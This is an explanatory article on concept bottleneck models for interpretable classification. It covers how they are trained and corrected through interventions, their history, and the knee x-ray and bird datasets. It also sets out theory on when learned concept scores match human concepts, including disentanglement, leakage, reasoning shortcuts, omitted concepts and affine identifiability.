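# Training classifiers on expert-labelled concepts, and whether it makes their representations match human ones

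## How a classifier is trained to decide through expert-defined concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts from an image a set of features that experts already have names for, and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. For a knee x-ray, the features could be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the class could be the severity of arthritis. An ordinary neural network computes severity from pixels through layers of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a radiologist who doubts its answer has little to inspect. With a bottleneck model, she can compare a short list of predicted findings with the x-ray, change an entry, and see how the predicted severity responds.

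A concept is a feature that people name and use when they reason about a case. A concept label is an annotation saying whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in an example. A concept score is the model's own prediction of the concept, and it is the number the user reads. Training pulls the scores towards the labels, but it does not guarantee that a score represents what a radiologist means by "bone spur" rather than something that tends to accompany bone spurs in the training data.

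### From the x-ray to the grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the method its name and its standard form. Write x for the image, c for the list of k concept labels that came with it, and y for the severity grade. The model has two parts. The function g maps the image to k concept scores, and the function f maps those scores to a predicted grade, so the whole prediction is

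ŷ = f(g(x)).

The k scores are the only information about the image that f receives, and that restriction is the bottleneck. An existing network can be given a bottleneck by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a training signal that ties each unit to one concept. For the knees, g was ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, with ten output units for ten clinical findings, and f was a small three-layer network. For a second task, naming the species of a bird, f was a single linear layer, so the score for each species is a weighted sum of the concept scores, with weights that anyone can read.

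Two losses measure the model's errors on its training data. The concept loss adds up the errors on every concept in every example, and the task loss adds up the errors on the final answer:

concept loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ D(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

task loss = Σᵢ D(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here i runs over examples and j over concepts, and D is whatever measure of error suits the quantity. Koh and colleagues used squared error for the knees, where findings and grades are numbers on a scale, and cross-entropy for the birds, where each attribute is a yes or a no. They compared three ways of fitting f and g:

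- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions in place of the labels.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f on g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss.

The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. Joint training approaches ordinary training, which ignores the concepts, as λ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequential scheme as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy among models that still predicted concepts well, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

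The choice of training scheme affects what the concept scores mean. Suppose g misses half the cases of sclerosis, a thickening of the bone under the cartilage. Under independent training, f learns how much weight to give sclerosis from radiologists' labels, then applies that weight to g's much less reliable score. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this a train–test mismatch and describes it as the drawback of the scheme that keeps concepts closest to their human meaning. Under sequential training, f can learn to give the unreliable score less weight, while the grade still has no effect on how g is trained. Under joint training, errors on the grade also adjust g, so a unit labelled "sclerosis" can drift towards whatever helps predict severity, as long as the concept loss does not rise too much. This is one cause of leakage, in which the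 scores carry information that helps with the task but is not in the concept labels.

### Soft scores, hard scores and corrections

A soft concept score is a continuous value, such as a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the unbounded number t that the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns into a probability. A hard score is either 0 or 1, and can be obtained by rounding the probability. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another way, in which the model draws each score at random, using the predicted probability as the chance of a 1.

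A small invented example shows how the pieces fit. Say a model has three concepts and has to decide whether a knee is severely arthritic. Its scores are 0.8 for joint space narrowing, 0.2 for a bone spur and 0.6 for sclerosis. The class layer has weights 2, 3 and 1 and a constant of −3.2, and it answers "severe" when the total is above zero:

2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 − 3.2 = −0.4

The sigmoid of −0.4 is about 0.40, so the model answers "not severe". A radiologist looks at the film and sees an obvious spur. She replaces 0.2 with 1 and leaves the rest alone:

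2 × 0.8 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 − 3.2 = 2.0

With a high spur score, the probability of severe arthritis rises to about 0.88 and the prediction changes to "severe". An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value and updates the class prediction accordingly. It also serves as an explanation, because it shows that the model would have predicted "severe" if the spur score had been high.

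In this example, rounding also discards information that can change the decision. With hard scores, the original knee is recorded as having narrowing and sclerosis but no spur, and the total is −0.2. A spur score of 0.45 instead of 0.2 would still round to zero and leave that total unchanged, whereas with soft scores it would raise the total to 0.35 and change the decision to "severe". The extra information may reflect real uncertainty about a faint spur, or something else about the knee that has leaked into the spur unit, and the score alone does not show which. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which hard scores are a remedy for leakage but often reduce accuracy because they discard information contained in the probabilities.

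When Koh and colleagues intervened on their sequential and joint bird models, they had to choose values for "yes" and "no", because these models feed logits, not probabilities, to the class layer, and a logit has no natural value for "definitely yes". They set each corrected unit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for a yes, and to the 5th percentile for a no. They also corrected related concepts together, because "red wing" and "black wing" are separate units but a person who looks at the wing answers both at once. Splitting a feature with several possible values into several yes-or-no concepts is common, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists it among the constraints that make interventions feasible.

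The term "intervention" comes from causal inference, where it means changing something in the world, but here it means changing a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis, but correcting the model's swelling score can still improve its prediction, because swelling is informative about the grade.

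Interventions are also a reason to use a bottleneck. A network can learn to predict the concepts and the class separately from the same hidden layers. Even if its concept predictions are excellent, editing them does not change the class prediction, because the class prediction does not depend on them. Adding a direct path from the image to the class, alongside the concepts, makes interventions less reliable, because information about the spur may still reach the class prediction by that path after the radiologist has corrected the spur score.

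### Passing a vector instead of a number

A list of concepts can be too short for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a test of this from photographs of celebrities' faces, with 256 classes and only six labelled concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 combinations, so no class layer working from hard scores could tell all 256 classes apart. One fix is to add unlabelled units next to the labelled ones and let training determine what they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this makes interventions much less effective, which is unsurprising because the class layer can get the information it needs from the unlabelled units.

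Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each concept a vector of m numbers. For every image and every concept, the network computes two vectors, v⁺ for the case that the concept is present and v⁻ for the case that it is absent. A scoring function looks at the pair and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. The class predictor then receives the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

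for each concept, so the bottleneck is k × m numbers wide instead of k. Training is joint, with a weighted sum of task loss and concept loss as before.

In the bone spur example, where p = 0.2 and m = 2, if v⁺ = (1.0, 0.5) and v⁻ = (−0.3, 0.4) for this knee, the class predictor receives (−0.04, 0.42). When the radiologist says there is a spur, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives v⁺, (1.0, 0.5). To prepare the class predictor for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a procedure they call RandInt, which randomly replaces each p with its true label a quarter of the time during training.

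The drawback of a CEM is a looser connection between what the user reads and what drives the decision. The user reads a spur probability of 0.2, but the class predictor uses a vector that the network computed from the image. Two knees with the same spur probability can have quite different spur vectors, even after a radiologist has corrected both to "present". The vectors' extra capacity lets a CEM do well with an incomplete list of concepts, but it can also hold information that has nothing to do with spurs.

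### Older versions of the idea

Deciding through named intermediate steps is much older than deep learning. In the early 1980s, programs could induce decision rules from examples. The rules were often correct but unreadable. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, addressed this problem using chess. A chess expert split the question "is this position won for White?" into named sub-questions, such as whether a check on the white king gives Black a useful delay, and kept splitting until a programmer could code each remaining test directly. An induction program then built a small decision tree for each sub-question from the expert's examples, starting at the bottom, and each finished tree became a single attribute for the level above. This procedure is close to the sequential scheme. For king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion,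 rules built from 325 examples misclassified 15 of 209,718 legal positions.

Gaines (1995), in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, later gave an induction program only the low-level tests for the same endgame, with none of the expert's sub-questions. The program recovered much the same top-level structure, which Gaines explained by the expert's knowledge already being present in the choice of tests. Shapiro's tests were also computer code, so they meant exactly what the programmer had written. A bone-spur score is an estimate from pixels, and most of the modern difficulty comes from that estimation. In an early medical example, *Learning Intermediate Concepts in Constructing a Hierarchical Knowledge Base* (Fu and Buchanan, 1985) described a program that learned intermediate concepts, such as disease states, between low-level features and a diagnosis. Fu and Buchanan tried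 it on the causes of jaundice.

Computer vision researchers took up the idea in 2009 under the name "attributes". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits of a face, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a final classifier compared only their lists of trait scores. Three crowdworkers labelled each image, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed. They collected over 125,000 confirmed labels for less than $5,000. Because many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, they also trained a second set of classifiers for resemblance to particular people's eyes, noses and mouths. Using the named traits alone cut the previous best error rate by about 24%, and using both sets cut it by about 32%.

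Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals that did not appear in the training pictures, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. A system that can already detect stripes and hooves can recognise a zebra in a picture given only a written description of one. They assembled a dataset of 50 animal classes described by 85 attributes.

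End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and bottlenecks remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to turn almost any deep network into a bottleneck model with accuracy competitive with the original, and carried out the first systematic study of interventions. Labelling the concepts was still the main expense. Many bottleneck models since 2023 do without these labels and take their concept scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. However, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) report in *CHOQOLATE* that the score for "tail" can be high on a picture that shows only a cat's face.

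### The knees and the birds

Two datasets recur throughout the literature, and their labels differ in ways that affect what a result on either one can show.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The class is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the usual measure of severity on x-rays. Radiologists rated 18 other findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight because they were absent in at least 95% of the training data, and kept ten: bone spurs at four sites, sclerosis at four sites, and joint space narrowing on each side of the knee. Two readers rated the grade and the narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, and a single reader rated everything else.

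These labels come from experts, except for some of the zeros. Apart from joint space narrowing, the Initiative rated the extra findings only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and filled in zeros, so a zero for sclerosis can be either a radiologist's reading or an assumption. The filled-in zeros also made it nearly impossible to use the findings to distinguish grade 0 from grade 1, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

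The bird photographs come from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, or CUB (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each photograph labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Birders use these attributes, but the annotators were crowdworkers, not birders. Each annotation came from a single worker, and where one saw a red belly, another ticked "rufous", a reddish brown. Findings about CUB are therefore evidence about how non-experts apply an expert vocabulary, not about expert labelling.

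To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues pooled the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", all of them get that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species, and later work, including the CEM experiments, often reuses this version. Pooling produces class-level labels, which are the same for every example of a class. The OAI labels are instance-level, meaning they describe each knee separately, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Attribute work used class-level labels from the start. The animal collection of Lampert and colleagues has one row of 85 values per species, as ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* documents.

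Pooling gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. These labels usually describe the birds accurately, but they fail where the sexes or the young look different, or where a branch hides the wing. Pooling also affects training, because a network could get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting that species' list, whatever colour the wing in the photograph is. A network trained on the knee data cannot use this shortcut, because the grade does not determine the findings.

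### What "aligned with human concepts" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Concept accuracy, or how well the scores match the labels on held-out examples, is easy to measure. Koh and colleagues treat it as an estimate of alignment, but caution that a validation set can contain the same accidental correlations as the training set. The measure is also limited by how consistently people label. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) had people label everyday objects with attributes such as "furry" and "has wheel", and found that even the researchers agreed with one another only 84.3% of the time.

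A representation is aligned in a stricter sense when each readable unit tracks exactly one human concept and changes with it in a consistent direction. Farhadi and colleagues recognised early on that a unit could be accurate without meeting this standard. In a dataset of cars, buses and trains, every wheel has metal around it, so a "wheel" classifier may learn "metallic" instead. Held-out accuracy on more cars and buses would not reveal this error, but a test on a wooden carriage could. In their training images, the labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71. In a new set of images, the true correlation was 0.17, but the two classifiers' predictions still correlated at 0.56. Choosing features that separated cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and likewise within each other class, reduced the correlation between the predictions to 0.28.

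Whether people can use the scores correctly depends as much on the person as on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested corrections on a synthetic robot-classification task, where a plain concept bottleneck model was 83.9% accurate without them. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when a perfect source corrected every concept, 90.6% with expert-level corrections, and 87.5% with corrections from a language model. Most experiments on interventions, including those of Koh and colleagues, use the dataset's own labels as corrections, so they measure the effect of near-perfect correction.

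## Theory: what it means for a learned feature to match a human concept

A bone-spur score can match the radiologist's label on every held-out x-ray and still depend on something other than spurs. To rule that out, we need to know how the score would behave on knees the dataset may not contain, such as one that keeps its spur while everything else about it changes. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) used this question to define alignment between a model's units and a person's concepts in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*.

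### The world, the machine and the person

Their account distinguishes three things that are often all called "concepts". The generative factors, G, are whatever in the world produced the image. For an x-ray, these include the bone, the soft tissue and the angle of the beam. The machine representation, M, is the set of numbers the network computes from the image. The human vocabulary, H, is the set of concepts a particular person applies to the same image, and only these come with names.

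H need not match G. A colour-blind person cannot tell apart some wavelengths that helped produce a picture. Most people who judge whether an apple is ripe know nothing of the biology that ripened it and go by whether it is red. A network that perfectly recovered the physical causes of an image could therefore still be unreadable to people. To keep their first definition simple, Marconato and colleagues assume that the person understands some of the factors directly, so those factors can stand in for H. The same definition then applies to the map from H to the machine's units.

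### Turning one knob

Suppose a network has unnamed units and a person wants to name them. She has a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the units' values. She turns the "size" knob, which enlarges the object in the image and leaves its shape, colour and position alone. If one unit moves and the rest stay still, she can call that unit "size". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer. It works, they argue, when each readable unit has the form

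Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out the single factor that unit j tracks, Nⱼ is independent noise, and μⱼ is the function that turns the factor into the unit's value. Two conditions apply:

- **D1.** While the factor π(j) keeps its value, Mⱼ does not change, whatever anyone does to the other factors. Every concept the person understands also has at least one unit.
- **D2.** As the factor increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

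These conditions allow units to come in any order, use any scale, decrease as the concept increases, or duplicate one another, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. They do not allow a unit to mix concepts. For example, a unit that adds size to brightness fails D1, although an affine map may be able to undo that kind of mixture. In a bottleneck model, the concept labels provide the units' names, so nobody has to search for the "size" unit, but the name is misleading unless the unit meets the conditions.

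D1 is equivalent to what representation-learning researchers call disentanglement. One way to measure it is to hold factor i fixed, force the other factors to new values, and record the largest change in the distribution of unit j, averaged over the values of factor i. The representation is disentangled if every unit has some factor for which this average is zero. If a unit depends only on its own factor and independent noise, forcing the other factors to new values while its own is fixed doesn't change its distribution. Conversely, if holding one factor fixed means that changing the others has no effect on a unit's distribution, that factor is the one the unit depends on.

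Disentanglement alone is not enough to let a person interpret a unit, because it doesn't restrict how the unit encodes its factor. A unit that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly disentangled, since no factor changes its output. So is a unit that outputs 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 for sizes 1 to 4. The second unit encodes size fully, but a person who increases the size sees the output jump up and down and cannot predict the next value. D2 excludes both units. For a yes-or-no concept, D2 requires only that the average score differ between yes and no, so it matters mainly for graded findings such as joint space narrowing.

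The conditions are hard to test. One measure that Marconato and colleagues discuss fits a linear predictor from the units to the concepts and checks whether each unit helps to predict only one concept. A perfect score implies both D1 and D2, but an imperfect score is ambiguous, because a unit that varies nonlinearly with its concept also lowers it. They prefer to test D1 separately, by changing the factors and observing how the units respond. This is easy when a program draws the images, but nobody can add a bone spur to a patient's knee and leave the rest of the joint unchanged.

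### Shape and size units that reveal position

Marconato and colleagues illustrate a failure of D1 with dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes (sprites) on a black background. A network learns to predict shape and size from full labels, with every sprite in the centre of the image. They then freeze the network and move the sprites towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. A new classifier, which receives only the shape and size units, must tell which corner each sprite is closer to. It does better than chance, so the units carry information about position, which neither label encodes.

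A made-up size unit shows how this can happen. Let the unit add up the white pixels, with slightly more weight for those further to the right, so that its value is

area × (1 + 0.1h)

where h is the sprite's average horizontal distance from the centre. For centred sprites h is zero and the unit equals the area exactly. Move a sprite of area 100 three steps to the right and the unit reads 130. Three steps to the left, it reads 70. More labels for centred sprites would not correct this, because the unit already fits them all.

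An aligned representation cannot leak in this way. Marconato and colleagues consider a label that depends only on factors the concept scores should not encode. They define leakage as the improvement in log-likelihood between the best possible prediction of that label without the scores and the best possible prediction with them. Suppose the scores depend only on shape, size and independent noise, and position varies independently of shape and size. The scores are then statistically independent of position, so they cannot improve the prediction of a label that depends only on position, and leakage is zero.

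The argument is sound, but much of it follows directly from the definition. The practical difficulty is achieving D1 on all the images a model will process. In the dSprites case, D1 can hold for centred sprites and fail everywhere else. Setting position independently of size also matters, because in a collection where large sprites usually sit on the right, even a perfect measurement of size would help to predict position. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, argued that this kind of dependence means extra concept labels can make leakage worse, because the better a score matches its own factor, the more it reveals about any correlated factor. The 2023 definition does not count such information as leakage, because the intervention on position breaks the association.

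The 2023 paper also claims the converse, that zero leakage on a task implies that the scores contain no information about the other factors. This does not follow. If a sprite's vertical and horizontal positions are independent, a unit that records vertical position does not help with a left-or-right task, but it still encodes position. The paper cites the data-processing inequality, which supports only the reverse implication, that scores with no information about the other factors have zero leakage. Zero leakage on one task therefore shows only that the scores leak nothing useful for that task.

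### Concepts that depend on one another

Some concepts influence others. Hot metal changes colour, so turning the "temperature" knob also turns the "colour" knob. Marconato and colleagues still require the temperature unit to depend only on temperature and the colour unit only on colour, so any link between the units must come from temperature's effect on colour. Heating the metal should then change both units, while painting it should change only the colour unit.

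Some concepts can share units without confusing people. A network might encode an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, or use several yes-or-no units for wing colour. In these cases, the definition requires each group of units to track one group of concepts, and the person must be able to follow the mapping within the group and reverse it. Psychology and user studies are needed to establish which mappings people can follow. Nose shape and sky colour would make a poor group, because a change in one could alter the units that a person reads for the other.

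Dependence between concepts also complicates corrections. Marconato and colleagues describe a model whose temperature and colour units both align with a person's concepts but are not connected to each other. When the person overwrites the temperature unit, the colour unit does not change, although she would expect hotter metal to have a different colour. A standard concept bottleneck model has the same structure, so a radiologist who corrects one finding has to work out for herself which others should change.

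### What a full set of labels leaves open

D1 is a claim about what happens when one concept changes and the others do not. Labels cannot enforce it if the training data never shows such a change. For example, if narrowing and a bone spur always occur together in a collection of knees, the labels cannot distinguish encoder A, which detects each finding separately, from encoder B, which detects only narrowing and outputs the result under both names.

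| Knee | Correct labels (narrowing, spur) | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings, in training | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neither finding, in training | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Narrowing only, new | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Spur only, new | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both encoders have zero concept loss, and a million more knees of the same two kinds would not distinguish them. Even if 1% of knees have one finding without the other, encoder B still gets 99.5% of all concept labels right. The pooled CUB labels are an extreme case because each species has a single list of attributes, so the training set contains at most 200 of the about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations of 112 attributes.

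A related problem was already known in neuro-symbolic AI, where a network predicts concepts and a logical rule, often written in advance, turns them into an answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* describes "reasoning shortcuts" as unintended optima in which the model answers correctly using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to models that also learn the class layer, as bottleneck models do, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

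In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, a model is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. A model trained without digit labels can get every answer right by classifying every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. For a reduced set of digits, they count roughly 60 such shortcuts, which give the right answers from the wrong concepts, when the rule for the sum is given, and about 100,000 when the class layer has to learn the rule too.

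A model has the "intended semantics" when each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept through a reversible recoding, and the class layer undoes that recoding before applying the correct rule. This is a weaker requirement than alignment. A model that swaps the names of 3 and 7 throughout still meets it, because the definition has no counterpart to D2.

### When training must find the intended concepts

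Bortolotti and colleagues prove that some tasks have no shortcuts. Their theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that the true concepts determine the answer, and that the class layer becomes less confident when the encoder divides its probability between two combinations of concepts that imply different answers. An encoder or class layer is definite if it always assigns all its probability to one output. Under these assumptions, if there are no shortcuts among the definite models, then every model that fits the answers as well as possible has the intended semantics.

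The proof first rules out any class layer that spreads its probability over several answers. Because the concepts determine the answer, a model with the best possible fit gives the right answer with probability 1. Now consider an encoder that spreads its probability over several combinations of concepts. It is a mixture of definite encoders, say the intended one and one other. The other must lead to a wrong answer for at least one combination in the data, or it would itself be a shortcut. On images with that combination, the mixture either outputs the wrong concepts for some and gets those answers wrong, or divides its probability on each image, which by the third assumption keeps the probability of the right answer below 1. Neither case reaches the best possible fit. Only definite models therefore need checking, which reduces an infinite search to a finite one. Takemura and colleagues (2026)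 treat the similar question of when logical rules leave only one possible reading of the concepts as a constraint satisfaction problem, and analyse how much computation it takes to solve.

Experiments on tasks with and without shortcuts mostly agree with the theorem. When the task was to sum the digits, which provably admits no shortcuts, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.) When the task was to say whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the answers but 0.09 on the digits. However, training does not always find the optimum. Without a small entropy term in the loss, the digit score on the sum task fell to 0.74, while the answer score stayed at 0.98. One likely reason is that an ordinary bottleneck model is not guaranteed to satisfy the third assumption.

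Concept labels remove much of this freedom. Bortolotti and colleagues show that if the labels cover every concept and every possible combination, the encoder has to output the true concepts. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes an encoder that already gets every combination right. Even with correct concepts, the class layer can rely on the wrong one when two concepts nearly always occur together, because the class labels in the training data do not show which is correct.

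They tested this by training on digit pairs that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even, and then testing on pairs that were even followed by odd.

| Extra training signal | F1 for the answer, familiar kinds of pair | F1 for the answer, even digit first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers for pairs of true digits, given to the class layer | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for every digit | 0.97 | 0.40 |
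| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row bears on concept labels. With every digit labelled, the model still failed on most of the new pairs. At least part of the fault lay in the class layer, which scored only 0.31 on those pairs even when the researchers gave it the true digits. That layer had weights for combinations of two digits, and nothing in training pushed the weights for "even, then odd" toward correct values. A plain weighted sum of separate concepts leaves fewer weights undetermined by training, but it cannot express the odd-or-even rule.

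### When the vocabulary leaves something out

So far, the list of concepts has been complete enough to determine the answer. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study lists that omit a concept the machine can use. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. Below the surface, both can shrink at once, which the traveller cannot make sense of without a concept of depth.

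Parisini and colleagues call an omitted concept frustrating when its relations to two known concepts contradict the relation between those two. In their example, the omitted concept is depth and the known concepts are two distances. Depth moves both distances in the same direction, but on the surface one distance rises as the other falls. To look for this pattern in a network, they compare the directions that a bottleneck model uses for its concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the same activations without labels. They give more weight to directions that change an ordinary classifier's answer near its decision boundary. In 50 simulations of each geometry, this weighted measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while a comparison of plain angles did not distinguish the two.

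An omitted concept can change how a model should use a known one, even if the known score is perfect. Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the known concepts alone, assuming Gaussian concepts and a task that depends on them linearly. The simplest case has one known concept k and one omitted concept u = rk + e, where k and e are independent and have variance 1. Let the class be "yes" whenever k + u is positive. Their formula then reduces to

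accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan |1 + r|

If the two concepts are unrelated, r is 0 and the best accuracy is 75%. It rises to about 81% for r = 0.5 and falls to about 65% for r = −0.5. The best weight on k is 1 + r, although k's true contribution to the class is 1. When r is −0.5, a person reading the weights would think k matters half as much as it does, because its weight also makes up for the missing u. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more accurate labels for k would not remove it.

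The concept scores can also become less accurate when the two parts of the model train jointly. Across 600 synthetic datasets, bottleneck models made larger errors in predicting concepts, and distorted the correlations between them more, when the omitted concept opposed the known ones than when it reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did about equally well in both conditions, so the task was not harder.

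The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues trained models to detect sarcastic headlines and to tell gulls from terns in the CUB dataset, first with two concepts and then with a third that they already knew to be frustrating. Adding the third concept reduced the measured conflict between the first two in both tasks, with p = 0.0488 each time. These comparisons used ten cross-validation folds, whose training sets overlap, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The missing concept was also known in advance, so it remains untested whether the measure can lead experts to one that nobody has named.

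### Whether there is a single target

People differ in what they mean by a word, so there may be no single "human concept" for a score to match. Marconato and colleagues accept that people differ. In their account H belongs to a specific person, so a model's alignment has to be judged relative to that person. The word "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and useless in one for her patient. They also warn that labels from a public repository can have a familiar name but a meaning that the user does not share.

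How much this matters depends on how the experts disagree. Suppose one radiologist calls a bony growth a spur once it reaches two millimetres, and another only once it reaches three. A score that rises with the size of the growth can serve both, because each can apply her own cut-off. Suppose instead that one of them also counts thickened bone nearby as part of the finding. A score that tracks her concept will change when only the thickening changes, which violates D1 for her colleague's concept. No single unit can then match both concepts, and training on the radiologists' pooled labels may produce a score that matches neither.

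Marconato and colleagues relax the requirement in two ways. Alignment can be approximate, because people often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. It also needs to hold only for the concepts and concept values that come up in the exchange. For example, a model that explains which apples are ripe needs a reliable concept of "red" but perhaps not of "blue". For larger differences, they suggest training on generic labels and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it. They describe estimating alignment without a full set of that person's labels as an open problem.

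The objection therefore rules out a single universal target, but a model can still align with a specific reader or with a group whose members apply the same criteria.

### Conditions under which labels fix meaning

For a given reader, concept labels settle what the scores mean if:

- the reader would have assigned the same labels;
- the image contains enough evidence to decide each concept;
- the training examples include every combination of concepts that the model will meet in use;
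- within each combination, everything without a label, such as position or the make of the scanner, varies as widely as it will in use;
- the scores match the labels in value, and not only after rounding.

The class layer can be trusted only if two more conditions hold. The vocabulary has to include the concepts the class depends on, and the training data has to give the correct class for each combination of those concepts, unless the designers write the classification rule themselves.

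The pooled CUB labels include far too few combinations of concepts, and the knee labels include more. But the knee labels contain filled-in zeros, and most findings were labelled by only one reader, so a second radiologist can't be sure from these labels that the model's "sclerosis" feature matches her own concept of sclerosis.

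## Theory: when an affine map is enough to recover the concepts

A network can spread the information needed to recover a concept over several units, so that no single unit tracks it. Sometimes a weighted sum of those units recovers the concept. An affine map consists of such weighted sums plus constants, so it can mix, stretch and shift the axes of a representation but cannot bend them. Hidden factors are identifiable up to an affine map if training recovers them except for an unknown map of this kind. Labelled examples can then determine the map, and they need not include every combination of concepts.

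### Size and brightness on the wrong axes

Suppose a set of images shows objects that differ only in size s and brightness b, and a trained network stores

z₁ = s + b

z₂ = s − b

Neither unit means anything to a person. The first is 4 for a large, dim object (s = 3, b = 1) and also 4 for a small, bright one (s = 1, b = 3). Together, though, the two units determine both factors exactly:

s = 0.5 z₁ + 0.5 z₂

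b = 0.5 z₁ − 0.5 z₂

For the large, dim object z is (4, 2), and the first formula gives 2 + 1 = 3, the correct size.

Networks end up with mixed axes because the class layer can undo the mixing. If a class score should equal 2s + b, the layer can compute it as 1.5 z₁ + 0.5 z₂. Both expressions equal 7 for the same object. The predictions and the task loss are identical, so training on class labels alone does not favour the readable axes over the mixed ones. The same holds for any mixture that a linear layer can reverse.

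Concept labels do distinguish them. A concept bottleneck model uses the labels during training, and affine re-mapping uses them afterwards. In affine re-mapping, someone freezes the network, labels some images for size, and fits the weights on z₁ and z₂ by regression.

Now let size and brightness be equal in every training image. Then z₂ is always 0 and z₁ is always 2s, so

predicted size = 0.5 z₁ + w z₂

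fits every label perfectly, whatever the value of w. Many regression methods choose the smallest weights that fit, which here means w = 0. For the object with z = (4, 2), the prediction is then 2 instead of 3. Brightness gets the same formula and also comes out as 2, when it should be 1. More labels from the same collection would not help, but a single labelled object with s = 3 and b = 1 would, because 2 + 2w = 3 only if w = 0.5.

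Near-equality is almost as bad when the labels are noisy. The standard error of w is roughly the standard deviation of the label noise divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of z₂. With 100 labels and standard deviations of 0.5 for the noise and 0.1 for z₂, the standard error is about 0.5, as large as the weight itself.

### How many labels a general affine map needs

An affine map from a representation with d units has d weights and one constant for each concept, and each noise-free label gives one equation. Recovering the map therefore requires at least d + 1 labelled examples per concept, and those examples must not all lie in a common hyperplane, as they did when z₂ was always 0. The same examples can be used for every concept if someone labels all the concepts in each example.

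Recovering concepts with an affine map takes far fewer labelled examples than the theory of alignment requires in general. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and an unrestricted encoder could be wrong on any combination missing from the training data. If the representation is an affine mixture of exactly those ten concepts, 11 suitable examples determine the map for all 1,024. This holds only if the representation stays affine for the unlabelled combinations.

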